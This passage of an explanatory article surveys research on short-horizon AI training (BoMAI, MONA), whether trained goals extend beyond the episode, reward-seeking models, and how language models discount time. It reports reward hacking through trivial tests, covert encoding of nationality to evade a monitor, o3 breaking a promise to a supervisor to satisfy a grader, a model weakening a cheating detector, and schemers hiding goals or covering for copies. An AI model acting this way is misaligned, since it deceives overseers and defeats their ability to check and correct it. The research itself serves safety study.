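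Dai worried that an answer designed to persuade the operator might also persuade everyone the operator later talks to, and that a sufficiently persuasive bad idea could permanently damage humanity's prospects. Cohen thought this was unlikely unless an agent was trying to cause it. That is a reasonable answer for most side effects, but BoMAI does select for persuasiveness inside the room, and the operator may carry a persuasive idea outside.

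Christiano worried that people who relied on answers that merely look good would fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. Cohen and colleagues propose two variants of BoMAI that might give better answers. The first puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question, and rewards one if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no. Both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that an intelligent opponent will expose a convincing falsehood, but Dai pointed out that this works only if deception is easier to expose than to carry out.

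The second variant scores BoMAI on how well it helps the operator predict events. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and states a probability that it will happen. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, raising the operator's estimate from 50% to 90% improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11. Persuading the operator of a falsehood would usually lower the score.

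Part of the original causal argument no longer holds in this variant, since the score depends on events outside the room after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues compensate by building the agent to predict the record of outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect that record. The agent then has no incentive to change those outcomes because its designers have imposed this assumption, which may be false, since the operator can act on the agent's advice.

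## MONA: training a language model to look one step ahead

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in January 2025. It applies a short horizon like BoMAI's to the training of existing language models. Training gives each action credit only for its immediate reward, and an overseer (a person or another model) adds a judgement of how useful the action looks for the future.

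The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* calls a hack multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the high reward alone. People may miss such a hack because the first action can look harmless even though it weakens the check on the second.

### What each action gets credit for

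Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely the more credit it receives. Let rᵢ be the reward at step i and Aᵢ the overseer's approval of the action at that step. The two methods credit the action as follows:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

Setting γ = 0 removes every term after rᵢ from the ordinary sum, and adding approval gives the MONA objective. An ordinary agent can learn to take an action because of what the action makes possible later, even if nobody understands the connection. Under MONA, later benefits count only if the overseer foresees them.

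In practice, the developers let the model act through a whole episode, split the record into single steps, add any approval to each step's reward, and run the usual training algorithm on those steps.

The paper also proves that a MONA agent can gain from an action only through the immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval, whereas an ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, but none to prepare a deception for later.

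### A two-step exploit

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's reward is the share of those tests it passes. Trivial tests look slightly worse to the overseer but are much easier to pass:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: overseer's score for the tests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Step 2: share of tests passed | 0.6 | 1.0 |
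| Credit for step 1 in ordinary training, γ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Credit for step 1 in MONA | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests whenever γ is above 0.25. To prevent this at γ = 1, the overseer would have to mark trivial tests down by more than 0.4, which requires noticing how much they will help later. Under MONA, giving thorough tests any higher mark is enough, so the overseer can prevent the exploit without recognizing it.

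### Easy tests and coded summaries

Google DeepMind ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The model was already good at such problems, so the developers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. It wrote ten tests per problem, and another copy of the model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Both methods used the same rewards.

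After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent later settled on programs that always returned the same value. Over ten training runs per method, it earned more reward than the MONA agent but did badly on separate tests that it hadn't written, on which the MONA agent did much better.

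In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why MONA doesn't also lead to trivial tests, since they are correct. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a score that measured correctness alone. With such a score, trivial and comprehensive tests could both earn 0.8 in the example, and MONA would favour neither. The trained model's choice would then depend on its tendencies before training, whereas ordinary training would favour trivial tests at any γ above zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA removes the pressure to write bad tests than that it teaches a model to write good ones.

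In the second experiment, the same model judged invented loan applications. It summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The developers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

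The ordinary agent scored nearly 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the debt burden of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had little disposable income left. When the developers switched only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4.

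To test whether this was a multi-step hack, the developers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the slanted tone also worked on the copy, so the summary alone accounted for most of the effect. Later, the agent's own decisions were considerably better than the copy's, which suggests that it had learned to write and read a private code.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the developers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this shaped the strategies it tried.

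Another experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The developers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through their opening bids, but under both methods they went back to competing.

### Looking further ahead

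Long episodes were too difficult to set up with language models, so the last experiment uses a simple 4×4 grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get two boxes into the hole if it first blocks the camera with a box. The overseer's approval for each step is the value of the new position to a policy that aims to push in only one box.

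Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. Ordinary training produced the hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% under MONA. This confirms the original result using the original data, but doesn't independently replicate the training.

MONA could also undo the hack. An agent that always blocked the camera at the start of MONA training learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent trained from scratch. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, in addition to any effect on what the agent tries.

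In the grid, the developers could also count rewards from more than one step, using a sliding window of M steps, with approval standing in for what comes after the window. Suppose the agent can either push in one box at step 4, or block the camera and push in boxes at steps 9 and 14. The first plan is worth 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the second 2 − 0.14 = 1.86. The second box counts only if the window is at least 14 steps long, so the honest plan is better with any shorter window and the hack is better otherwise.

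Approval matters most when the window is short. Without it, an agent that looks three steps ahead in this example has no reason to move towards the hole, so the safe and useful windows run from 4 to 13 steps. Good approval extends this range down to a single step. When the developers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer window to become competent, but the length at which it began to hack hardly changed. Lindner estimated that windows of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer windows were safe.

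A longer window doesn't always improve performance, however. In an example like the one in *MONA*, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path, which totals 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which totals −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again.

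Windows longer than one step also let rewards from beyond the window affect training indirectly. With a two-step window, the credit for step 1 depends on what the agent does at step 2, and the reward from step 3 has shaped that behaviour. The developers expect this to be less dangerous than ordinary training but find its effects hard to predict.

### Approval in place of foresight

When training uses a one-step window, any foresight it gives the agent comes from the overseer, but the agent can still outperform the overseer. Suppose the overseer rates each action by the total reward they could get if they took over afterwards. The agent can always copy the overseer's next action, and it chooses a different one only if that leads to a higher total. *MONA* proves that an agent trained perfectly on accurate ratings of this kind gets at least as much reward as the overseer would.

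But approval can't just be the reward that follows. If Aᵢ equals the discounted sum of the agent's later rewards, the MONA objective becomes the ordinary one. In the two-step example, an overseer who waited to see how many tests the program passed would give thorough tests an approval of 0.6 and trivial ones 1.0, so training would again favor trivial tests.

The developers produced this failure in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval, instead of judging the summary by how it looked. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide by nationality. Because the copy never changed during training, the agent only had to influence whatever produced the outcome and didn't need to cooperate with its own later self.

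Predictions that are too accurate can cause the same problem. An overseer might use a prediction market, in which traders bet on how much reward an action will lead to. Traders who noticed the coded nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

Filan describes the dangerous case as partial understanding, in which the overseer approves a hack because they foresee its high reward but not the bad means of getting it. For example, an overseer might approve of a book's first paragraph because the book will sell well, without realizing that it will turn into propaganda. An overseer who didn't foresee the reward wouldn't approve the plan for that reason, and one who foresaw the bad means would reject it. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is unlikely when people think through the consequences themselves, but agrees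 that it could happen with a prediction market.

The noise experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because random errors don't consistently favour preparing for a hack, while a person's mistakes may follow a pattern that does. Lindner considers random noise a fairly benign kind of error and leaves open whether real overseers have biases that would reward such preparation.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the grid experiment with a kind that a developer might have. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run with adjusted classifiers produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has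 no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hack back, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

The loan experiment didn't require much foresight either. Its monitor checked only for nationality, and nothing rewarded the agent for putting useful facts in the summary. Lindner explained that the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat almost everything relevant. He would expect performance to drop if the applications were long and the summary's length was limited, unless the overseer also judged which facts were useful.

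### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent a hack that needs only one action. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The developers discouraged this by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each character of code. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, nearly as much as the maximum reward for passing the tests, whereas a genuine solution of 100 characters would reduce it by only 0.2. The same penalty probably encouraged the ordinary agent's multi-step hack, because returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

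Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, is also a one-step hack. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, which Lindner says is already close to MONA. A pleasing falsehood can earn a high rating immediately, so shortening the horizon doesn't protect against sycophancy.

A hack might also arise if one step accidentally leaves something useful for a later step. In the loan task, MONA doesn't reward the agent for encoding nationality in the summary, but it does reward the decision step for using any trace of it that is there. Filan asked why the agent hadn't learned to do this. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and thought stronger training might produce this behavior.

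The developers argue that one-step hacks are easier to find and fix because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead people and less time to do damage. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a step. People can easily judge whether one click is safe but may not be able to tell whether it is useful, while a day of independent work could contain an entire hack. In an online discussion of *MONA*, one of the developers suggested letting a computer-using agent take perhaps 100 basic actions per step. Lindner generally advises using the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. Choosing that length requires the same kind of estimate as the shutdown timer did.

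### Plans the overseer can't recognize

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning a good plan. Its developers give the example of move 37 in the second game between Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and turned out to be excellent. An overseer who didn't see the move's value beforehand would not have approved of it, so the developers think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn.

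Filan doubted this move was the best example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He thought some openings that Go programs discovered fit better, since people saw their value only after following them for about ten moves. He proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement of each position as the approval signal, to measure how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that such a program could become clearly superhuman, because people can recognize many good moves they wouldn't have found.

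In Go, winning is what the designers want, so MONA would give up strong moves for little benefit. MONA makes more sense when the reward is unreliable and a strategy nobody understands is as likely to be a hack as a discovery. In early 2025, its developers advised against using it on existing systems because serious reward hacking was still rare and people could usually detect and correct it.

That advice looks less secure now. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks where the score differed from the real aim. The gap between success on the score and real success grew from 26.4% when agents had 10 steps to 57.8% when they had 100. This shows that hacking has become common on the longer tasks for which MONA is intended, but not that MONA would close the gap, because the number of steps available to an agent isn't its training horizon.

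Better feedback on individual steps may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final result lets an agent take shortcuts along the way, and it describes rewards for single steps as one remedy. But the ordinary agents in Google DeepMind's experiments also received such rewards, and they still learned to hack because training added later rewards to each step's reward. More precise credit assignment doesn't always help either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), it left the hacking in a set of grid worlds essentially unchanged. More precise credit still pushes an agent towards a faulty reward, whereas MONA removes the later part of that reward and relies on the overseer to replace it.

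Independent tests on realistic tasks would help show how much this reduces performance. The developers tried more realistic settings at first but couldn't get even ordinary multi-step training to work well in them. They expected it to be easier with newer models, but said in the online discussion that the core team had moved on to other work. Their theorem covers only what training rewards, so it doesn't show whether one-step training gives a model one-step motives.

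## Whether a trained model's goals end with the episode

Even if training rewards only what happens within an episode, the trained model's goals may extend beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of maximizing coins within those ten minutes, or over all time. If both goals lead to the same actions during the ten minutes, they earn the same reward. Carlsmith gives this example in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later. He compares training to evolution, which has been selecting for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens over the next trillion.

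### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. This period can't be longer than the training. If training runs from January to July, no update can depend on what happens in August.

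The episode that training incentivizes can differ from the one that developers define. Suppose the developers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. An agent that counted the next day's reward as its own would give the 10 units away whenever its discount factor γ was above 0.1. If training pushes the agent towards giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. As Carlsmith understands it, simple policy-gradient methods, which reinforce an action according to the reward that follows it within the episode, teach the agent to take the 1 unit.

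A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but its later predictions reuse some of the computation it does now. Training therefore also favours computation that only helps later. So even if we count each prediction as an episode, training can push the model to look beyond the end of that episode.

### Learners with γ = 0 that acted for later steps

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents trained only on immediate reward really ignore the future. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and raises its reward at the next step by 1:

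| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, but these learners had γ = 0, so they should have defected. When they learned by a basic policy-gradient method alone, they almost always defected.

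The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's γ was still 0. The outer loop ranked agents by their reward on the last step of each interval, and agents that had been cooperating did better on that step.

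Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. In an example from the paper, five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector earns −0.5. If we follow the rewards in the table further, both defectors soon earn less than the cooperators, and selection replaces them.

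Agents can sometimes learn to cooperate without an outer loop. The researchers also tried Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's value from the rewards that followed it. With γ = 0, agents in 10 of 30 runs learned to cooperate most of the time. When such an agent defects several times in a row, only the first defection earns 0.5 and the others earn −0.5, which lowers its estimate for defecting until cooperation looks better. This happened only from a particular starting point, which included an artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly; otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

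Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Many learners rotate among copies of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most cases, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. All the Q-learning agents defected.

In a simulated news service, showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions of what readers would click, but it also changed the readers faster, and context swapping didn't noticeably reduce this effect. The researchers suggest that swapping failed because the copies of the environment became too different for the same behaviour to be best in all of them.

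In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy had a single adjustable number, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a large model. Carlsmith thinks an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than the main training algorithm. But the experiments show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour if something else in the process selects for the long term.

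### A trading agent that starts afresh each day

The share-trading system mentioned earlier, which starts a new copy each morning, raises the same problem. Each copy takes over the previous one's positions, and the developer scores it only on that day's profit. Suppose ordinary trading earns 10 units a day, and a copy can spend 1 unit to set up a trade that will earn tomorrow's copy 3. Today's profit is then:

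| | Today's copy sets up a trade | Today's copy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's copy set one up | 12 | 13 |
| Yesterday's copy didn't | 9 | 10 |

If every copy sets up a trade, each day after the first earns 12 units, and the average over 100 days is 11.97. If no copy does, the average is 10. This supports the participant who expected training to favour copies that help their successors. But today's copy always earns 1 unit more by not setting up a trade, which supports the reply that each copy would accept its predecessor's help without helping its successor.

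Which of them is right depends on how the developer compares versions of the model during training. If the developer tries several versions from the same morning's positions and reinforces the most profitable one that evening, the version that sets nothing up wins by 13 to 12, or by 10 to 9. If each version instead has its own account for several days, it inherits the trades it set up itself. A version that sets up trades then wins after only two days, because it earns 9 and then 12, an average of 10.5, while a version that sets nothing up earns 10 a day. If the versions take turns with the same accounts, as in context swapping, whichever version comes next benefits from the trades.

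The first participant also pointed out that the helpful agent needn't reason about its successors, since helping may simply be how it acts. Selection can produce such an agent. But a copy that understood its situation and deliberately maximized its own day's profit would still keep the unit.

Another participant suggested that copies could arrange to penalize successors that stop cooperating. For example, yesterday's trade might make today's copy lose 2 units unless it sets up another such trade. Today's copy would then earn 12 by continuing and 11 by stopping, so even a selfish copy would continue the chain, although it would have had no reason to start it. Such trades may be hard to find on an ordinary stock market, but an agent with more ways to act might have better options.

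### Longer episodes and longer goals

If training episodes last a month, training directly pushes a model to care about the whole month, but not about the next trillion years. As Carlsmith points out, training still penalizes a model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of something later. He nevertheless thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model would have more practice at predicting distant consequences and could use those habits to pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model used to caring about a month would more readily care about the indefinite future than one used to five minutes, but he admits he can't justify this.

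Longer episodes are a concern even if the model's goal ends with the episode. A model whose goal is reward within a month-long episode has a reason to join an attempt to seize the reward system if the attempt would increase that reward before the month ends.

Training on short episodes can also produce long-term goals when developers intend it to. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, so it might reward actions that look likely to help, much as MONA's overseer does. The model's goal might then become the approval of the people judging it, or the profit itself. Carlsmith worries that such judgements don't distinguish well between long-term goals. An evaluator may correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others. A model that doesn't aim to avoid that harm would then earn as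 much approval as one that does.

### What different reward-seekers would do

Much of the debate in 2026 concerns reward-seekers, models that want reward itself or something very close to it, such as the approval of a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output). *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, places them in a wider family of "fitness-seekers", models that want to do well by whatever standard training or developers use to select them. Such goals are simple and apply to every training task, so training could plausibly produce them.

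These models differ in how much they care about beyond the present action. The table also includes models that want influence, meaning they want to be the ones doing the work after deployment, even if they get less reward as a result.

| What the model wants | Deception | Takeover | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the present action | Misleads people if this raises its own credit | Nearly impossible in one action, unless actions cooperate | Has no reason to help them |
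| Reward in this episode | Games the grader, but doesn't mind if developers withdraw it later | Worthwhile only if it pays off within the episode | Reports them if reporting earns reward |
| Reward beyond the episode | Hides misbehaviour to protect later reward | Can prepare over many episodes | Covers for them and works with them |
| Influence once in use | Hides anything that might make developers withdraw it | Plausible once it is confident of success | May cover for them to avoid withdrawal |

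A model that cares only about the credit training gives to its present action can still take later steps into account, because in ordinary reinforcement learning that credit includes the discounted rewards of later steps. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action gets the same credit, and the model behaves just like one that wants reward for the whole episode. The two behave differently when actions receive separate credit. Suppose that at step 10 the model could give up 1 unit of credit for its present action to prevent a penalty of 5 on its action at step 2. A model that wants the highest total would do it, but one that cares only about the present action would not.

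The definition of an episode matters just as much. Redwood Research defines it as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not be a single conversation. If a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, the report is a separate episode. A model that cares only about the present episode has no reason to lie in the report to protect the earlier work. But if it believes its entire deployment is one episode, it might have enough time to take over.

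A model that wants reward only in the present episode should also be easier to detect. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the model control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants only present reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then decide not to use the model, whereas one that wants influence or reward in later episodes has a reason to refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it may stop believing such offers after developers have trained it not to accept them.

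A model that cares only about reward for its own episode may still care about the distant future, because someone could deliver that reward years later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that people or AI systems trying to take power could promise such delayed rewards. Suppose helping them lowers the model's reward by 1 unit today, and they promise 1,000 units in three years. A model that doesn't discount would help if it saw more than a 0.1% chance of receiving the reward. With γ = 0.99 per day, the promised reward is worth less than 0.02 units today, so the model would refuse even if it were certain to receive it.

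Selfish copies might find it hard to cooperate in a takeover, since whichever copies ended up controlling the reward system would have no selfish reason to reward the others for helping. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because rewarding the others would by then require so little that even slight goodwill towards them would be enough to motivate it.

### Which kind training favours

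A model that wants reward beyond the episode loses reward in training only when that goal changes what it does. If it gives up 0.1 units of reward to help another copy of itself whenever it can, and the chance comes up in one training episode in 1,000, its average reward falls by only 0.0001. If episodes never affect one another, it may lose nothing, and training would do little to remove the goal. An online essay argues that episodes in current training often don't affect one another.

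The essay predicts that models will more often have chances to give up some of their own reward to help another copy get more. When several copies work on one program and each receives reward for its own part, a copy that stops to help another earns less. A copy that lies in a separate report to cover for earlier work loses reward on the report. These chances also make it harder for a model to hide that it wants reward for other copies, because it can often get some right away. A model that wants paperclips can't get many in training and has little reason to try.

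The model could avoid losing its goal by acting, during training, as if it cared only about the present episode. This is worthwhile only if the model is patient enough. Suppose that acting on the goal brings the model 1 unit of utility a day, but leads training to remove the goal by the end. Hiding the goal brings nothing until training ends and 1 unit a day from then on. With N days of training left and a discount factor of γ per day, hiding is better only if γᴺ is above 1/2, so training must end within one half-life. A model with a half-life of a week would not hide its goal through a month of training, even if the goal covered every copy of itself.

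Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a more general reason why reward alone may not determine a model's goals. A model that wants reward, a schemer that wants reward only as a means to power, and a collection of narrow habits could all earn close to the maximum reward, so which one emerges depends on other influences. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because reward-seekers don't have to work out why reward is useful. Narrow habits may be faster still. In favour of schemers, there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, but as with randomly drawn goals, counting them doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

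Pretraining may also matter, because much of the text a model learns from treats an AI system as a single being with one name, which could lead the model to count every copy as itself. Developers may later accidentally favour models with longer-term goals when they reject models that fail honesty tests and keep those that conceal their goals.

The essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would want reward only within the episode. It gives a 25% chance that the model would want reward beyond the episode and hide this in training, and a 20% chance that it would want this without hiding it. These are personal estimates, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. The argument about interactions is the most useful one for developers, because they can check whether their training episodes affect one another and change the setup if the episodes don't.

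### Drift after training

Even if training produces a model whose goals are limited to the present episode, those goals may change. The goal of getting reward in this episode differs only in scope from the goal of getting it in all episodes, so a small change could turn one into the other. The change might not affect the model's actions within a single episode, in which case training would not correct it. A model whose goals end with the episode also has no reason to prevent later copies from having different goals.

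A model with a long-term goal has a reason to spread that goal. Redwood Research describes how one copy might acquire such a goal during an unusually ambitious task and pass it to others through shared notes, memory files or further training. Only one copy would need to acquire it. If the chance were one in a million per task, and tasks were independent, the probability of this happening at least once would be about 63% over a million tasks and close to 100% over ten million. Even then, the goal might not spread. Redwood Research suggests limiting the channels through which copies communicate, and testing models throughout their use instead of only at the start.

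### Evidence from real models

Some trained models act on what they believe a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped.

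Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A similar trend appeared for harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. The model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or the law, while its choices among those three changed much less.

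The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite newer evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell.

But these results don't show why a model follows the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so it can pursue something else later. A companion list of research questions, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), calls the first explanation more likely for current models but acknowledges that the results fit both. It proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. If the model wants approval only as a means to a long-term goal, it should lose interest in graders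 that can't affect that goal.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a simpler experiment that led to a similar disagreement. The user asks o3 for a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards a number that breaks the instruction. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early one, sometimes even after a warning that people would read its reasoning. At times it decided that the warning was a bluff. Some people who saw the model's reasoning concluded that it only wanted reward within the episode, but one of the researchers wrote that "we can't tell what it is." A commenter objected that a schemer would not expose itself for so little. The researcher answered that a schemer might correctly expect developers not to seriously retrain it over such a minor offence. But the researcher doubted that this model had a coherent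 long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

Neither experiment offered the model a choice between reward in this episode and reward in a later one, so neither measured how far ahead its concern extends. One weak sign of concern beyond the episode comes from a model that researchers had trained to cheat for reward. When they asked it to help write a detector for such cheating, it tried to make the detector worse, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. But the researchers had set out to produce a cheating model, so its behaviour may not be typical.

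Asking a model directly to choose between an earlier and a later reward may not show whether its goals end with the episode either. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models identified the prompt as a test and chose what they predicted the evaluators wanted.

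## Language models choosing between sooner and later

Researchers have estimated how steeply language models discount by offering them a choice between a sum of money now and a different sum later. Such ordinary money questions are less likely to look like a safety test than questions about a grader.

### A thousand dollars now

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 to be received 1 to 60 months later. From a model's choices at each delay, they estimated the later sum that it valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum were $2,000 at 24 months, money 24 months away would have a weight of 1/2. The weights for all the delays form a discount curve.

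They compared each model's curve with an exponential one (constant γ) and a hyperbolic one, 1/(1+kD). GPT-4o's answers fit the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Larger models fit the hyperbolic curve better than smaller models did, and the exponential curve worse.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But a model's patience depends on the discount parameter k as well as the shape of its discount curve. A hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. If a hyperbolic and an exponential curve both halve the value of money 12 months away, the hyperbolic curve leaves 17% of its value at 60 months and the exponential curve leaves only 3%. With a k ten times as large, the hyperbolic curve would leave 2% at 60 months.

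The sooner payment was always immediate, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would plan to wait and later change its mind, as a hyperbolic discounter can. The researchers also limited the main analysis to models whose answers formed a consistent curve, so the trend describes only those models.

### A questionnaire designed for people

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The table converts their estimates of k, and the human figures they cite, into the value of $100 a year away:

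| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in a year | Delay that halves the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $63 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 | 400 days |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $17 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $10 | 40 days |

By these figures, the models are far more patient than people. However, the delays in the questionnaire are all well under a year, so the dollar values assume that the same curve continues for longer delays.

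A second test on the two Qwen models gave very different results. The researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between them. Qwen3-4B had a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. Qwen3-8B had a switching point for only 8 questions, with a median k of 0.057. At those medians, $100 in a year is equivalent to $13 now for the smaller model and $5 for the larger one, both lower than for the human controls.

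The same model can be both more and less patient than people partly because of how the questionnaire is scored, which is by finding the k that best fits the answers. Someone who always took the later sum, without looking at the delay, would get a very low k and a perfect consistency score. The models' consistency scores of 89% to 93% are therefore weak evidence that they weighed money against time.

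When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason before answering, it had a switching point for even fewer questions, only 10. It turned down $85 in a week for $31 today, partly because of possible inflation, although prices would have to nearly triple within the week for the two sums to be worth the same. It still took the $31 when the alternative was $620. When the researchers told it to answer as a heroin patient, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 over the $924 and the $925 over the $47.

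### Answers that form no curve

Other researchers looked for a discount curve and mostly didn't find one. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sum of $6 to $80 and a larger one up to 180 days away. They estimated how a model's chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later sum was larger. An agent that discounts needs a larger premium to accept a longer delay.

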